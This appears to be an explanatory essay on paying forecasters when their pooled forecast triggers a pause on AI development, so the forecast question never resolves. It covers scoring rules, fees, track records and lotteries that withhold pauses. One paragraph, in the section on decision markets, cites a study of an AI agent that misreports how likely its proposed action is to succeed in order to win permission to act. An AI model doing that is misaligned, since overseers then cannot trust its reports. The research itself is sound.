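# How to reward forecasters when their forecast triggers a pause that prevents the event

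## Forecasts that trigger a pause and then cannot be checked

Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities, wait to see what happens, and pay or rank the forecasters by how close they came. Under some proposals for AI safety, a developer or regulator would halt work that might cause a disaster if a panel of forecasters judged the disaster likely enough. If no disaster follows, nobody finds out whether one would have happened without the halt, so the organisers have no outcome by which to pay the panel.

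Economists call the general problem of getting honest answers that cannot be checked "information elicitation without verification". Most of the payment schemes they have devised compare one person's answer with other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend their use yet in science, policy or business. A pause makes the problem harder because the forecast itself helps decide whether there will be an outcome to check, and because the forecasters may care more about the pause than about the payment.

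### A panel and a 20% threshold

Suppose a developer plans to build a new AI system. Ten forecasters each report the probability that the system will cause a specified disaster within two years if work continues. The organisers take the simple average of the ten numbers, and the work stops if the average is 20% or more.

The *trigger* is the rule that starts the action, its *threshold* is 20%, and the *pause* is the halt. The *trigger question* is how likely the disaster is without a pause, and its answer determines whether there is one. The *pooled forecast* is the average of the ten reports. A question *resolves* when its answer is known and the organisers can score the forecasts against it. For example, a question about tomorrow's rain resolves tomorrow.

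Each forecaster also holds some private evidence, called a *signal*. One may have seen an unpublished test result, while another knows how a similar safeguard failed elsewhere. The panel exists to combine these signals, and a single one can determine whether the work stops. If nine forecasters report 18% and the tenth, who has seen an alarming test result, reports 40%, the pooled forecast is 20.2% and the work stops. If the tenth had reported 35%, the pooled forecast would have been 19.7% and the work would have continued.

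Such a small difference invites manipulation by anyone with a *stake*, meaning anything a forecaster gains or loses from the pause itself, apart from payment for the forecast. An employee with shares in the developer may lose money if there is a pause, while a campaigner who has argued for one for years gets what they wanted. Much of the theory leaves out such stakes. Lehmann's model assumes that respondents do not care what the asker does with their answers, though Lehmann notes that advisers who do care behave very differently and need different mechanisms. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, gives the example of forecasters who might play up extreme climate events because they want a carbon tax.

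The trigger question also needs careful wording. The economist Abaluck (2026) gives an example in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*: if a company releases a named future system by a set date without certain biological safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people worldwide within one year after the release date? The incident counts only if access to the system contributed substantially to it.

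Even with all that fixed, "if there is no pause" can mean either that the panel's reports lead to no pause or that the work goes on whatever the panel reports. Under the first reading, the panel saw little to worry about, so the world is probably safer than average and a forecaster will give a lower number. The trigger should use the higher number from the second reading, because the decision is whether to let this particular work continue. Karger and colleagues deal with a similar ambiguity in policy questions by telling forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect immediately, with all else unchanged.

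### Paying for honest probabilities

Lehmann objects to the organisers paying the ten forecasters a flat fee for their views, because a careful estimate takes effort and a flat fee gives nobody a financial reason to make it. Payment has to depend on the report, but the obvious way to do this fails.

The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting platform Metaculus explains how a scoring formula can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Someone who reports the true chance, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while someone who reports 5% scores 0.80.

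A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. If every other report earns less, the rule is *strictly proper*. The quadratic rule is a standard example. For a reported probability q, it pays

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens,
- 1 − q² if it does not.

If a forecaster believes the chance of the disaster is 30%, the expected payment is 0.3 times the first amount plus 0.7 times the second.

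| Report | Payment if the disaster happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment at a belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | **0.79** |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects the highest payment from reporting 30%, and the same holds for any other belief. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p.

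That last term is also the amount a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting, and it is tiny when the misreport is small. The forecaster in the panel who believes 40% and reports 35% to keep the work going expects to lose 0.05², or 0.0025, out of a maximum payment of 1. At the low probabilities typical of catastrophe forecasts, the incentive to report honestly almost disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of an AI-related catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Someone who believed 2% and reported 0.3% would expect to lose about 0.0003. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability, a rule that is also proper but penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

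Both rules assume that forecasters care only about their average payment, so they are not averse to risk and have no other stake. The organisers need not check every forecast. As Lehmann points out, a proper rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant, and a fixed chance of being checked acts as such a constant. For example, researchers could ask for honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate and then repeat only one. But the chance of a check must not depend on what the forecaster reports. Under a trigger it does, because a higher report makes a pause more likely, and a pause prevents the check. This distorts the reports even of people with no stake.

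### Three reasons why the answer goes missing

Lehmann classifies elicitation problems by who can observe the truth, and when. A manager who asks for a forecast of next quarter's demand will know the answer after the quarter ends, so a proper scoring rule is the right tool. In Lehmann's harder cases, a forecast of disaster may go unscored for three separate reasons.

One reason these forecasts cannot be checked is that *the action removes the event*. Lehmann gives the example of expert advice on policy, where the policy-maker is unlikely ever to see the consequences of the decision not taken. Karger and colleagues make the same point about judgments of how a different policy would have turned out, which they call "counterfactual claims that can never be objectively resolved".

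The answer may also come too late. The question has a true answer that will eventually become known, but perhaps not within the forecasters' lifetimes. Karger and colleagues warn that the questions most relevant to policy on existential risk may take decades to resolve, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

Lastly, *the event can make payment worthless*. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. If the firm fails, nobody pays. An employee who believes the risk is 30% therefore considers only the case where the firm survives. Under the quadratic rule, reporting a probability q then earns an expected 0.7 × (1 − q²). An honest report earns an expected 0.64 and a report of zero earns 0.70, so the employee reports no risk. A catastrophe that kills the forecasters or destroys the money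 has the same effect.

Under the AI panel's rules, a pooled forecast above the threshold triggers a pause that prevents the event. If the forecast is 21%, the question therefore never resolves. At 19%, the work continues and the question resolves within two years. Late resolution is a smaller worry with a two-year limit, though it would matter again for a trigger about 2050. Payment would lose its value after human extinction, but an incident that killed a million people would leave most forecasters alive and most banks open. The disaster in the running example is survivable, so the difficulty there comes from the pause.

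Treating the absence of a disaster as a "no" doesn't work, because the trigger question was about what would happen without the pause. Suppose the panel reports 30%, the pause follows, and two years go by without a disaster. Paying as if the question had resolved negatively would give those forecasters 0.91 each, and would give the full 1 to a colleague who had reported 0%.

A pause may also delay the disaster without preventing it. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the delay from a measure milder than a full halt. Making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, according to that estimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If a six-month pause only delayed events by six months, a disaster due in month 10 would arrive in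 month 16, still inside the two-year window, but one due in month 20 would arrive in month 26, outside it.

A disaster after a pause would be some evidence that the worried forecasters had been right, but it would not resolve the trigger question, because the risk may have changed during the pause. The developer may have added safeguards, making the later risk lower than the one the panel judged, or rivals may have caught up, which could make it higher.

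### Pause triggers in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no law or company framework appears to tie a pause to a pooled forecast. Halts are usually based on what tests show a system can do. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper, urged governments to be ready to halt development "in response to worrying capabilities". It also urged companies to publish if-then commitments, which name a dangerous capability and the measures that follow if it appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) worked through an example. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes stopping training runs that exceed a set amount of computing power.

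The proposals of autumn 2026 have not changed this. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. In the passages that Lifland quotes, the government could block models that present an unacceptable risk, and the speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days after every significantly more capable model, whatever anyone forecast.

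Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own judgment, with no panel or threshold. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day wait. The delay was a proactive step, not a response to a safety incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, who want evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people and also discuss publishing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

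Abaluck's note of June 2026 is an exception, perhaps the only one. Abaluck argues that capabilities found in tests may be a poor guide to danger, or may show up only after the dangerous change has happened. Abaluck therefore proposes giving a set of AI forecasting models read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters if current and planned research continues. If the probability were high enough, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by imposing a pause, which would end once the forecast for resumed work had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck does not set a threshold, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

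In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which a group of AI models estimates the probability of catastrophes. The institute presents these estimates as an input to debate, whereas Abaluck would have a regulator block a new system's release if the forecast for it crossed a threshold. Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market, so that anyone could tell whether it came true. But a forecast of what will happen if a system is released cannot be checked once the release is blocked, however exact its wording. Abaluck would check the forecasting models on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, and compare them with human forecasters before relying on them. In the note, Abaluck does not propose a way to reward forecasts that trigger a pause.

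## Why scoring only the forecasts that resolve distorts them

The organisers could try to avoid the missing answer by dropping the words "if there is no pause" and asking the panel for the chance of a disaster within two years. Everyone would know the answer after two years, whether or not the work had stopped. But there may be no correct probability for the panel to give at the time of its forecast.

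### A question with no consistent answer

Suppose the forecasters agree that the chance of a disaster is 30% if the work continues and 2% if it stops. Suppose also that the work stops if they report 20% or more. No number they report can match the resulting chance, because a report of 20% or more lowers the chance to 2%, and any lower report leaves it at 30%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces social scientists' worry about self-defeating forecasts to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied with a paper on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied with one on market prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social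 predictions* that both replies use the same mathematics. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome that follows from publishing it, a correct forecast is a number for which R(P) = P. Such a number always exists if R is bounded and continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

On a graph of the resulting chance against the published forecast, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, so an unbroken curve has to meet it somewhere. Under the trigger, the curve stays at 30% until the forecast reaches 20% and then drops to 2%, so it jumps over the diagonal and no forecast is correct.

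If the response were more gradual, there would again be a consistent forecast, but it wouldn't be very useful because it would barely reflect the danger of continuing the work. Suppose the organisers slow the work in stages as the forecast rises from 19% to 21%, so that the chance of disaster falls steadily from 30% to 2%. The consistent forecast is then 19.7%. If the risk of continuing were 60% instead of 30%, the consistent forecast would be 20.4%. (The numerical examples in this section are original calculations unless the text credits a source.)

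Central banks face a similar difficulty. Suppose a bank changes interest rates whenever private inflation forecasts move away from its target. If forecasters expect the bank to succeed, they forecast the target whatever is happening in the economy, and the bank learns nothing from their forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of such forecasts is typically incompatible with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasts are right given how everyone responds to them. They concluded that the bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

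*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out how good the decision-maker's own information has to be. In one example, a company board uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement adds 20 to the company's value, but is enough trouble for the directors that they want one only if the company is otherwise worth less than 70. A company worth 65 trades at 85 because investors expect the replacement, and a company worth 85 under a good chief executive also trades at 85. In the model, the board can tell the two apart if its own estimate of the company's value is always off by less than 10, half of what the replacement adds. If the estimate is too rough, there is no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading.

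The board might instead commit in advance to act on the price alone, much as a trigger commits the organisers to act on the pooled forecast. Bond and colleagues prove that this does not give the board the policy it wants. If two companies with different underlying values had the same price, they would get the same treatment and still be worth different amounts, so their prices must differ. This requires the board to take the wrong action over a range of company values at least as wide as the gain from intervening. A better remedy is to add a second market for bets on whether the board will intervene. With both prices, the board can work out how much of the share price reflects the expected replacement.

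Forecasters can also escape the contradiction by randomising. Perdomo proved that forecasts chosen partly at random can match outcomes on average, and pass many finer tests of accuracy, however abruptly the world responds. On the panel's question, forecasters could publish a number just below 20% in 64% of cases and exactly 20% in the rest. Disasters would then occur in 20% of cases, as forecast. But the risk would be 30% when the forecast was just below 20% and 2% when it was exactly 20%, and almost two-thirds of the dangerous projects would go ahead. Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

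When a forecast can change the outcome, rewarding accuracy can encourage forecasters to misreport. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied forecasters who know how the world will respond to their reports. It found that even when some report would match the probability it brings about, a different report usually has the highest expected score. In its simulations with the quadratic scoring rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common. Forecasters gain by making the outcome more predictable as well as by predicting it well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions.

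On the plain question about the AI system, a lone forecaster does best by reporting exactly 20%. That report starts the pause, which cuts the risk to 2%, and earns an expected 0.95. Any report that lets the work continue earns at most 0.78. Even a forecaster who thought the risk of continuing was 6% would earn slightly more by starting the pause.

### Asking about the world without a pause

Adding "if there is no pause" back to the question removes the contradiction. The panel can report 30%, the work can stop, and 30% can still be right, because the question was about what would happen if the work continued. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a forecast affects the outcome through the decision people base on it. Specifying the decision in the question therefore removes that effect. The same paper warns that forecasters can then misreport to change the decision itself.

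The new wording also means that some forecasts again have no outcome to be scored against. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) describe the general problem in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. Once a decision-maker has chosen one action, no strictly proper scoring rule can evaluate forecasts about the others.

A fixed chance of being scored, as in Lehmann's example of the ten studies, doesn't distort forecasts, because it reduces the expected payment for every report in the same proportion. But suppose the organisers score a report of q with probability 1 − q and otherwise pay nothing, so higher reports are less likely to be paid. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% then expects 0.55 for reporting 30% and 0.70 for reporting zero.

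The organisers could correct for this by dividing each payment by the chance that they would score the report. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) includes such a division in its general formula for paying an expert whose advice determines a decision. But with a lone forecaster and a 20% trigger, the chance of scoring is 1 below the threshold and zero above it, so the division is impossible above the threshold. Chen, Kash and Ruberry note that the strict version of the guarantee requires the decision-maker to give every action some chance of being chosen.

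Chen and Kash also show that, under any proper rule, an expert's expected payment cannot depend on what they say about an action the decision-maker will certainly not take. So if the organisers ask a lone forecaster only the trigger question, every report of 20% or more must earn the same expected amount.

### Three ways to pay after a pause

The organisers still have to decide what to pay when the work stops. They could count the disaster as not having happened, cancel the question and pay nothing, or pay a fixed fee. The table shows what a lone forecaster would expect to be paid under each rule if they believed the risk was 30% and did not care about the pause itself.

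| Report | What happens to the work | Count as "no disaster" | Cancel and pay nothing | Pay a fee of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Continues | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 19% | Continues | 0.78 | **0.78** | 0.78 |
| 20% | Stops | **0.96** | 0.00 | **0.84** |
| 30% | Stops | 0.91 | 0.00 | **0.84** |
| 60% | Stops | 0.64 | 0.00 | **0.84** |

Once a pause is certain, *counting the disaster as not having happened* gives the best score to a report of zero. In a panel of ten who all believe the risk is 30%, one member can report zero and the work still stops, because the average is 27%. Each member therefore has an incentive to report zero and rely on the others to trigger the pause. If four do so, the average falls to 18% and the work continues.

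A lone forecaster cannot rely on anyone else to stop the work, so the best report is exactly 20%, the lowest that stops it. The same incentive also creates false alarms, because someone who believes the risk is 10% expects a score of 0.91 for honestly reporting 10% and 0.96 for reporting 20%.

*Cancelling the question* has the opposite effect, encouraging forecasters to report lower numbers. In the panel where nine people report 18% and the tenth believes 40%, an honest report from the tenth stops the work, and nobody gets paid. If the tenth reports 37% instead, the average is 19.9%, the work continues, and the tenth expects a payment of 0.76. The other nine also lose their payments if the work stops, so they too have a reason to lower their numbers.

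*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same weakness in markets that help a manager choose between two job candidates. A trader who can profit by correcting the price for candidate A pushes down the price for candidate B so that the manager hires A. The organisers then void the market for B, so the manipulation costs the trader nothing. Even traders with no interest in who gets the job have this incentive whenever the organisers cancel some of the markets and the prices help determine which ones.

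The effect of cancelling a question also depends on where the payment scale starts. Suppose the organisers give each forecaster a payment of 1 at the outset and deduct money for errors. If a pause cancels the question, everyone keeps the full payment, so anyone with any doubt about the outcome would prefer a pause.

*A fixed fee* can avoid both temptations if it is set correctly. Suppose a lone forecaster believes the risk is p. If p is below 20%, an honest report lets the work continue and earns an expected 1 − p(1 − p), which falls from 1 when p is zero towards 0.84 as p approaches 20%. The fee must be no more than 0.84, or some of these forecasters would gain by triggering a pause.

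Now suppose p is 20% or more. The best way to keep the work going is to report a number just below 20%, which earns almost

1 − p(1 − p) − (0.2 − p)² = 0.96 − 0.6p.

That is 0.84 for a belief of 20% and less for any higher belief, so a fee of at least 0.84 is needed to keep all these forecasters from hiding their concern. The only fee that satisfies both groups is therefore 0.84, which is what someone who believed exactly 20% would expect from an honest, scored report. For a threshold t of up to 50%, the same argument gives a fee of 1 − t(1 − t), or 0.91 for a threshold of 10%.

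Small errors in the fee give some forecasters a reason to misreport. With a fee of 0.80, forecasters who believe the probability is anywhere from 20% to just under 27% would do better by reporting slightly less than 20%. With a fee of 0.90, someone who believed it was 12% would do better by reporting a forecast high enough to start the pause.

Even with the right fee, forecasters earn nothing extra for accuracy above the threshold. A forecaster who believes 30% gets 0.84 for reporting 20%, 30% or 90%. The organisers learn that the forecaster thinks the risk is at least 20%, but the payment gives the forecaster no reason to say how much higher.

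The fee also weakens the incentive to investigate. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 40% could do a week's work that would move their estimate to either 30% or 50%. They would get 0.84 in either case, so the work would earn them nothing extra. If the work were equally likely to move their estimate to 10% or 70%, it would add 0.035 to their expected payment, all of it from the 10% case, where the project looks fairly safe.

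### The fee fails in a pool

The fee that works for a lone forecaster fails in a pool, because one honest report may not decide whether the work stops. Suppose four people report 15% and a fifth believes 30%. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is 18%, the work continues, and the fifth expects to earn 0.79. If the fifth reports 40%, the average reaches 20%, the work stops, and the fifth collects 0.84. Exaggerating earns the fifth forecaster an extra 0.05 and causes a pause that honest reports would not have.

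Forecasters can also gain by understating the risk. Suppose four people report 23% and the fifth believes 10%. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is 20.4%, the work pauses and everyone gets the fee of 0.84. If the fifth reports 7% instead, the average falls to 19.8%, the work continues and the fifth's expected score is 0.91.

The organisers could fix this by setting a separate fee for each person after collecting the reports. They would work out the person's tipping point, which is the number that person would have had to report to start the pause, given everyone else's reports. The fee would equal the score that someone who believed exactly that number would expect from reporting it honestly. In the first example, the tipping point is 40% and the fee is 0.76. The fifth forecaster does better by honestly reporting 30%, because the expected score of 0.79 is higher than the fee.

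With the ordinary quadratic rule, this works only if the tipping point is no higher than 50%. If nine people report 15%, the tenth must report 65% to start a pause. The organisers can handle such cases by deducting a further 1 from every scored forecaster if the disaster happens, and recalculating the fees to match. The rule remains proper because the deduction does not depend on the report.

Individual fees still rely on the assumption that each forecaster would hold the same belief whatever the others reported. Real forecasters have evidence in common, and the others' reports reveal something about the risk. Suppose a forecaster has seen an alarming test result and believes the risk is 30%. Colleagues have an even chance of having found alarming evidence too. If they have, the risk is 45% and the pool will stop the work. If they haven't, the risk is 15% and the work will continue. In either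 case, this forecaster's report won't change the decision.

The organisers will score the report only in the second case, where the risk is 15%. With the standard fee of 0.84 in the first case, reporting 15% earns an expected 0.856 overall and reporting 30% earns 0.845. Changing the fee does not remove this incentive, because the forecaster collects the same fee after either report. The forecaster therefore expects to earn the most by reporting 15%, although the trigger question is meant to elicit their actual belief of 30%. If several worried forecasters reason this way, they may keep the pooled forecast below the threshold even when their combined evidence justifies a pause.

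### Track records built from the safe cases

The same selection makes track records less reliable for organisers deciding whom to trust. Imagine 100 projects, 80 with a 5% risk and 20 with a 40% risk. A careful forecaster reports the correct risk each time, while a complacent one always reports 5%. The rest of the panel is careful, so the 20 dangerous projects never go ahead. Both forecasters gave the same answers on the other 80, so their records are identical.

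If all 100 projects had gone ahead, the careful forecaster would have averaged 0.914 and the complacent one 0.890. The pauses remove the cases in which their scores would have differed. A third forecaster who always reported 40% would still score worse, averaging 0.83 on the 80 safe projects against 0.95 for the other two. The scores therefore show who warns too often, but not who misses dangers that the rest of the panel catches.

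Good forecasters can look alarmist for the same reason. The forecaster who saw the alarming test result was right to say 30%, because the risk was 45% half the time and 15% the other half. After many such cases, the record would contain only those in which colleagues found nothing, and about 15% of them would have ended in disaster. Someone checking the record would conclude that the forecaster had stated twice the actual risk.

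Ranking forecasters by their average score also tempts them to avoid uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that doing so can improve their averages. They use the Brier score, a penalty equal to 1 minus the quadratic payment used here. Under this score, a forecaster whose average penalty is 0.04 will raise it by giving any forecast between 20% and 80%, whatever happens.

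A pause removes a question from everyone's average. Suppose a forecaster with an average payment of 0.95 believes a project carries a 15% risk. If they report this honestly and the question is scored, they can expect to earn 0.87, which would lower their average. If slightly exaggerating the risk would push the pooled forecast over 20% and trigger a pause, they can protect their average by exaggerating. A forecaster paid by the total of their scores, with nothing for cancelled questions, would instead have an incentive to keep the project going.

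The organisers also cannot use these records to check the threshold. After many projects, they could test whether disasters followed one in ten of the pooled forecasts of 10%. They could not test pooled forecasts of 30% this way, because each one would have stopped the work. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records would give the complacent forecaster as much influence as the careful one, and would give the person who correctly reported the alarming test result less than either.

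## Sometimes withholding the pause so that forecasts can be scored

The fees and track records went wrong because a pooled forecast of 20% or more has no chance of being scored. The organisers could change that by using a lottery to let the work continue in a small, known share of the cases in which the panel triggers a pause. They would then see what happens and pay the forecasters much more than usual, to make up for the small chance of payment.

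The idea comes from research on *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. People bet on what would follow from each of a decision-maker's options, and the decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast. Hanson suggested cancelling the bets on the other options, but Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of a profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also pretends that wind has no chance, the company chooses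 solar, and the trader expects to earn 0.22 for the correction.

Now suppose the company takes the less promising option 10% of the time. It multiplies the payments by 10 in those cases and divides them by 0.9 in the others. The trader then expects to gain 0.22 by correcting the solar forecast, whichever option the company favours, and to lose 0.32 by lying about wind.

### Why the decision no longer affects the payment

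Let d be the chance that the work continues once the panel has reported. With a 2% lottery, d is 1 below the threshold and 0.02 at or above it. If the work continues, the organisers score each forecast and divide the score by d. A forecaster who expects an average score of s therefore expects a payment of

d × (s ÷ d) = s.

The chance that a forecast is scored cancels out, so the expected payment is the same whatever the pool decides. An honest report therefore again has the highest expected payment under the quadratic rule.

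This solves the problem of the fifth forecaster, who believed 30% while four colleagues reported 15%. Exaggerating to 40% still starts a pause, but it now earns an expected 0.78, while reporting 30% earns 0.79. It also helps the forecaster who had seen the alarming test result and expected a score only if colleagues had found nothing. If the colleagues have found something too, there is now a 2% chance of a payment 50 times as large. Both possibilities therefore count equally in the expected payment again, and the best report is the honest 30%.

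Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a strictly proper payment exists only if every action keeps some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts, a condition they call *full support*. To see why it is necessary, suppose two forecasters disagree only about what will happen if the work continues. If the work has no chance of continuing, that disagreement can't affect what they expect to be paid, so any given report earns both the same expected payment. The same report is then best for both, and it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

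The trigger question covers only continued work, so continuing is the only action the organisers must keep possible. If they also wanted forecasts of the risk during a pause, they would sometimes have to pause projects that the panel thought safe.

Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters don't care which action the decision-maker takes. The lottery makes up for missing outcomes, but it doesn't correct the incentives of a forecaster who has a stake in the pause. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed, is rewarded for accuracy, and also values permission to act. The paper shows that, unless the agent values permission too much, the approval rule that best separates good proposals from bad ones also makes it better for the agent to misreport.

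### What a 2% lottery costs

If the organisers withhold the pause 2% of the time, a score that would normally earn $1,000 pays $50,000 in those cases. If the disaster has a 30% chance of happening without a pause, the lottery alone adds a 0.6% chance of disaster to each triggered case. The organisers can reduce that added risk only by making the payments larger and rarer.

| Chance of withholding the pause | Payment for a $1,000 score | Chance of disaster from the lottery, at a 30% risk | Triggered cases for each one scored |
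|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | 3% | 10 |
| 2% | $50,000 | 0.6% | 50 |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1,000 |

In Abaluck's example, the disaster kills at least a million people, so a 0.6% chance of it means at least 6,000 expected deaths per triggered case. The forecasters' expected pay is at most $10,000 for the whole panel of ten.

The budget also limits how small the lottery's chance can be. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest workable chance by dividing the largest total payment the organisers might owe, before multiplication, by their budget. If ten forecasters can each earn up to $1,000 before multiplication, the organisers need a budget of $500,000 for a 2% chance and $10 million for a 0.1% chance. No finite budget is enough if the chance can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

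The chance of withholding the pause need not be the same for every forecast above the threshold. Chen and colleagues (2014) note that the decision-maker can read the final forecast before choosing the probabilities, as long as none is zero and the payments match them. The organisers could withhold the pause in 2% of cases when the pooled forecast is 20%, and in 0.5% when it is 80%. If the forecasts are right, the lottery adds a 0.4% risk of the event in both cases. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters need not know the exact rule in advance, as long as they trust it to give every option a nonzero chance.

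The forecasters have to be indifferent to risk. Many people would rather have $910 for certain than a 2% chance of $45,500, although the averages are the same. Such people would want the pooled forecast to stay below 20%, where a score is certain, so a simple lottery brings back some of the incentive to play down danger.

The organisers could avoid this by paying everyone in chances to win the same $50,000 prize. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.91. If the pool was below the threshold, the forecaster would get a 1.82% chance of the prize. If the pool was above it, the forecaster would get a 91% chance, but only if the lottery let the work continue. The lottery does so 2% of the time, so the overall chance is again 1.82%. Anyone who simply prefers a better chance of the prize would then have no reason to care about the decision.

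Rare scores would also add little to track records. In the earlier example, only the 20 dangerous projects out of 100 could distinguish the careful forecaster from the complacent one. With a 2% lottery, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 would go ahead, which would leave the two records identical. Peer prediction, which compares forecasters' reports with each other, can be used without waiting for these rare spot checks.

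### Would anyone keep the promise?

The organisers already have the forecasts when the lottery selects a project to continue. Letting it continue gains them nothing on that project except the chance to pay forecasters for accuracy. It also protects the honesty of future panels, but a regulator looking at a 30% forecast of mass death is unlikely to give that much weight. If the disaster happened, the regulator would have to explain that it had seen the warning and let the project continue because of a random draw.

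Chen and colleagues (2011) recognised the problem in a much milder case, where a manager who wants honest forecasts about two software developers must sometimes hire the one expected to be slower. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and say that decision markets probably need a more believable design before anyone can use them. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probability with which they would take each action.

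Forecasters who doubt that the organisers will keep their promise to withhold the pause have a reason to understate the danger, even before any lottery is held. Suppose a lone forecaster believes the risk is 30% and thinks there is an even chance that the organisers would back out. The forecaster's chance of being scored is then 1% instead of the promised 2%, but the payment is still only 50 times the usual amount. An honest report earns an expected 0.40, while reporting 19% to keep the work going earns an expected 0.78.

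It would be worse still if the organisers backed out only when they privately thought a project was dangerous. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe a similar problem with health policy markets in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. A market might forecast higher mortality with a health programme than without it, even if the programme works, because governments adopt such programmes when mortality is high. If the organisers let only the safer projects proceed, forecasters would likewise report the risk of those safer projects. The lottery removes this bias only if the draw alone decides which projects proceed.

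A company that wants to build its system might have the opposite temptation, to rig the draw so that the pause is cancelled. A public draw would prevent that, and having a third party hold the money would make the promised payments believable. But neither would force a frightened regulator to let the work continue. A promise to obey the draw seems plausible for business decisions in which the worse option costs some money. It is hard to imagine a government openly making that promise, let alone keeping it, when the risk is a disaster of the kind Abaluck describes.

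### Randomising something cheaper

The organisers might look for something less dangerous to randomise than the whole pause, such as its start date, its scope or the choice of project. The payment would still be proper, but only for forecasts of the outcomes that the less dangerous lottery lets the organisers observe.

*Start date.* Suppose the pause usually starts at once but starts a month late in 2% of triggered cases. If the 30% risk is spread evenly over two years, the extra month carries a 1.25% risk, so the lottery adds a risk of 0.025% per triggered case. The organisers could then pay for honest forecasts of a disaster in the first month. They would still learn nothing about the other 23 months, which is a serious gap if the danger grows as the system becomes more capable. Delaying every pause by a month would make the one-month question resolve every time, but it would add a 1.25%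 risk, which is more than the original 2% lottery adds.

The lottery could allow a smaller version of the project, perhaps a training run with a tenth of the computing power. That would reward honest forecasts about the small run, but someone would still have to work out what those forecasts implied about the full one. The small run would then be a proxy, and Wang and Pfeiffer show that scoring against a suitable proxy can remove the need to randomise the decision.

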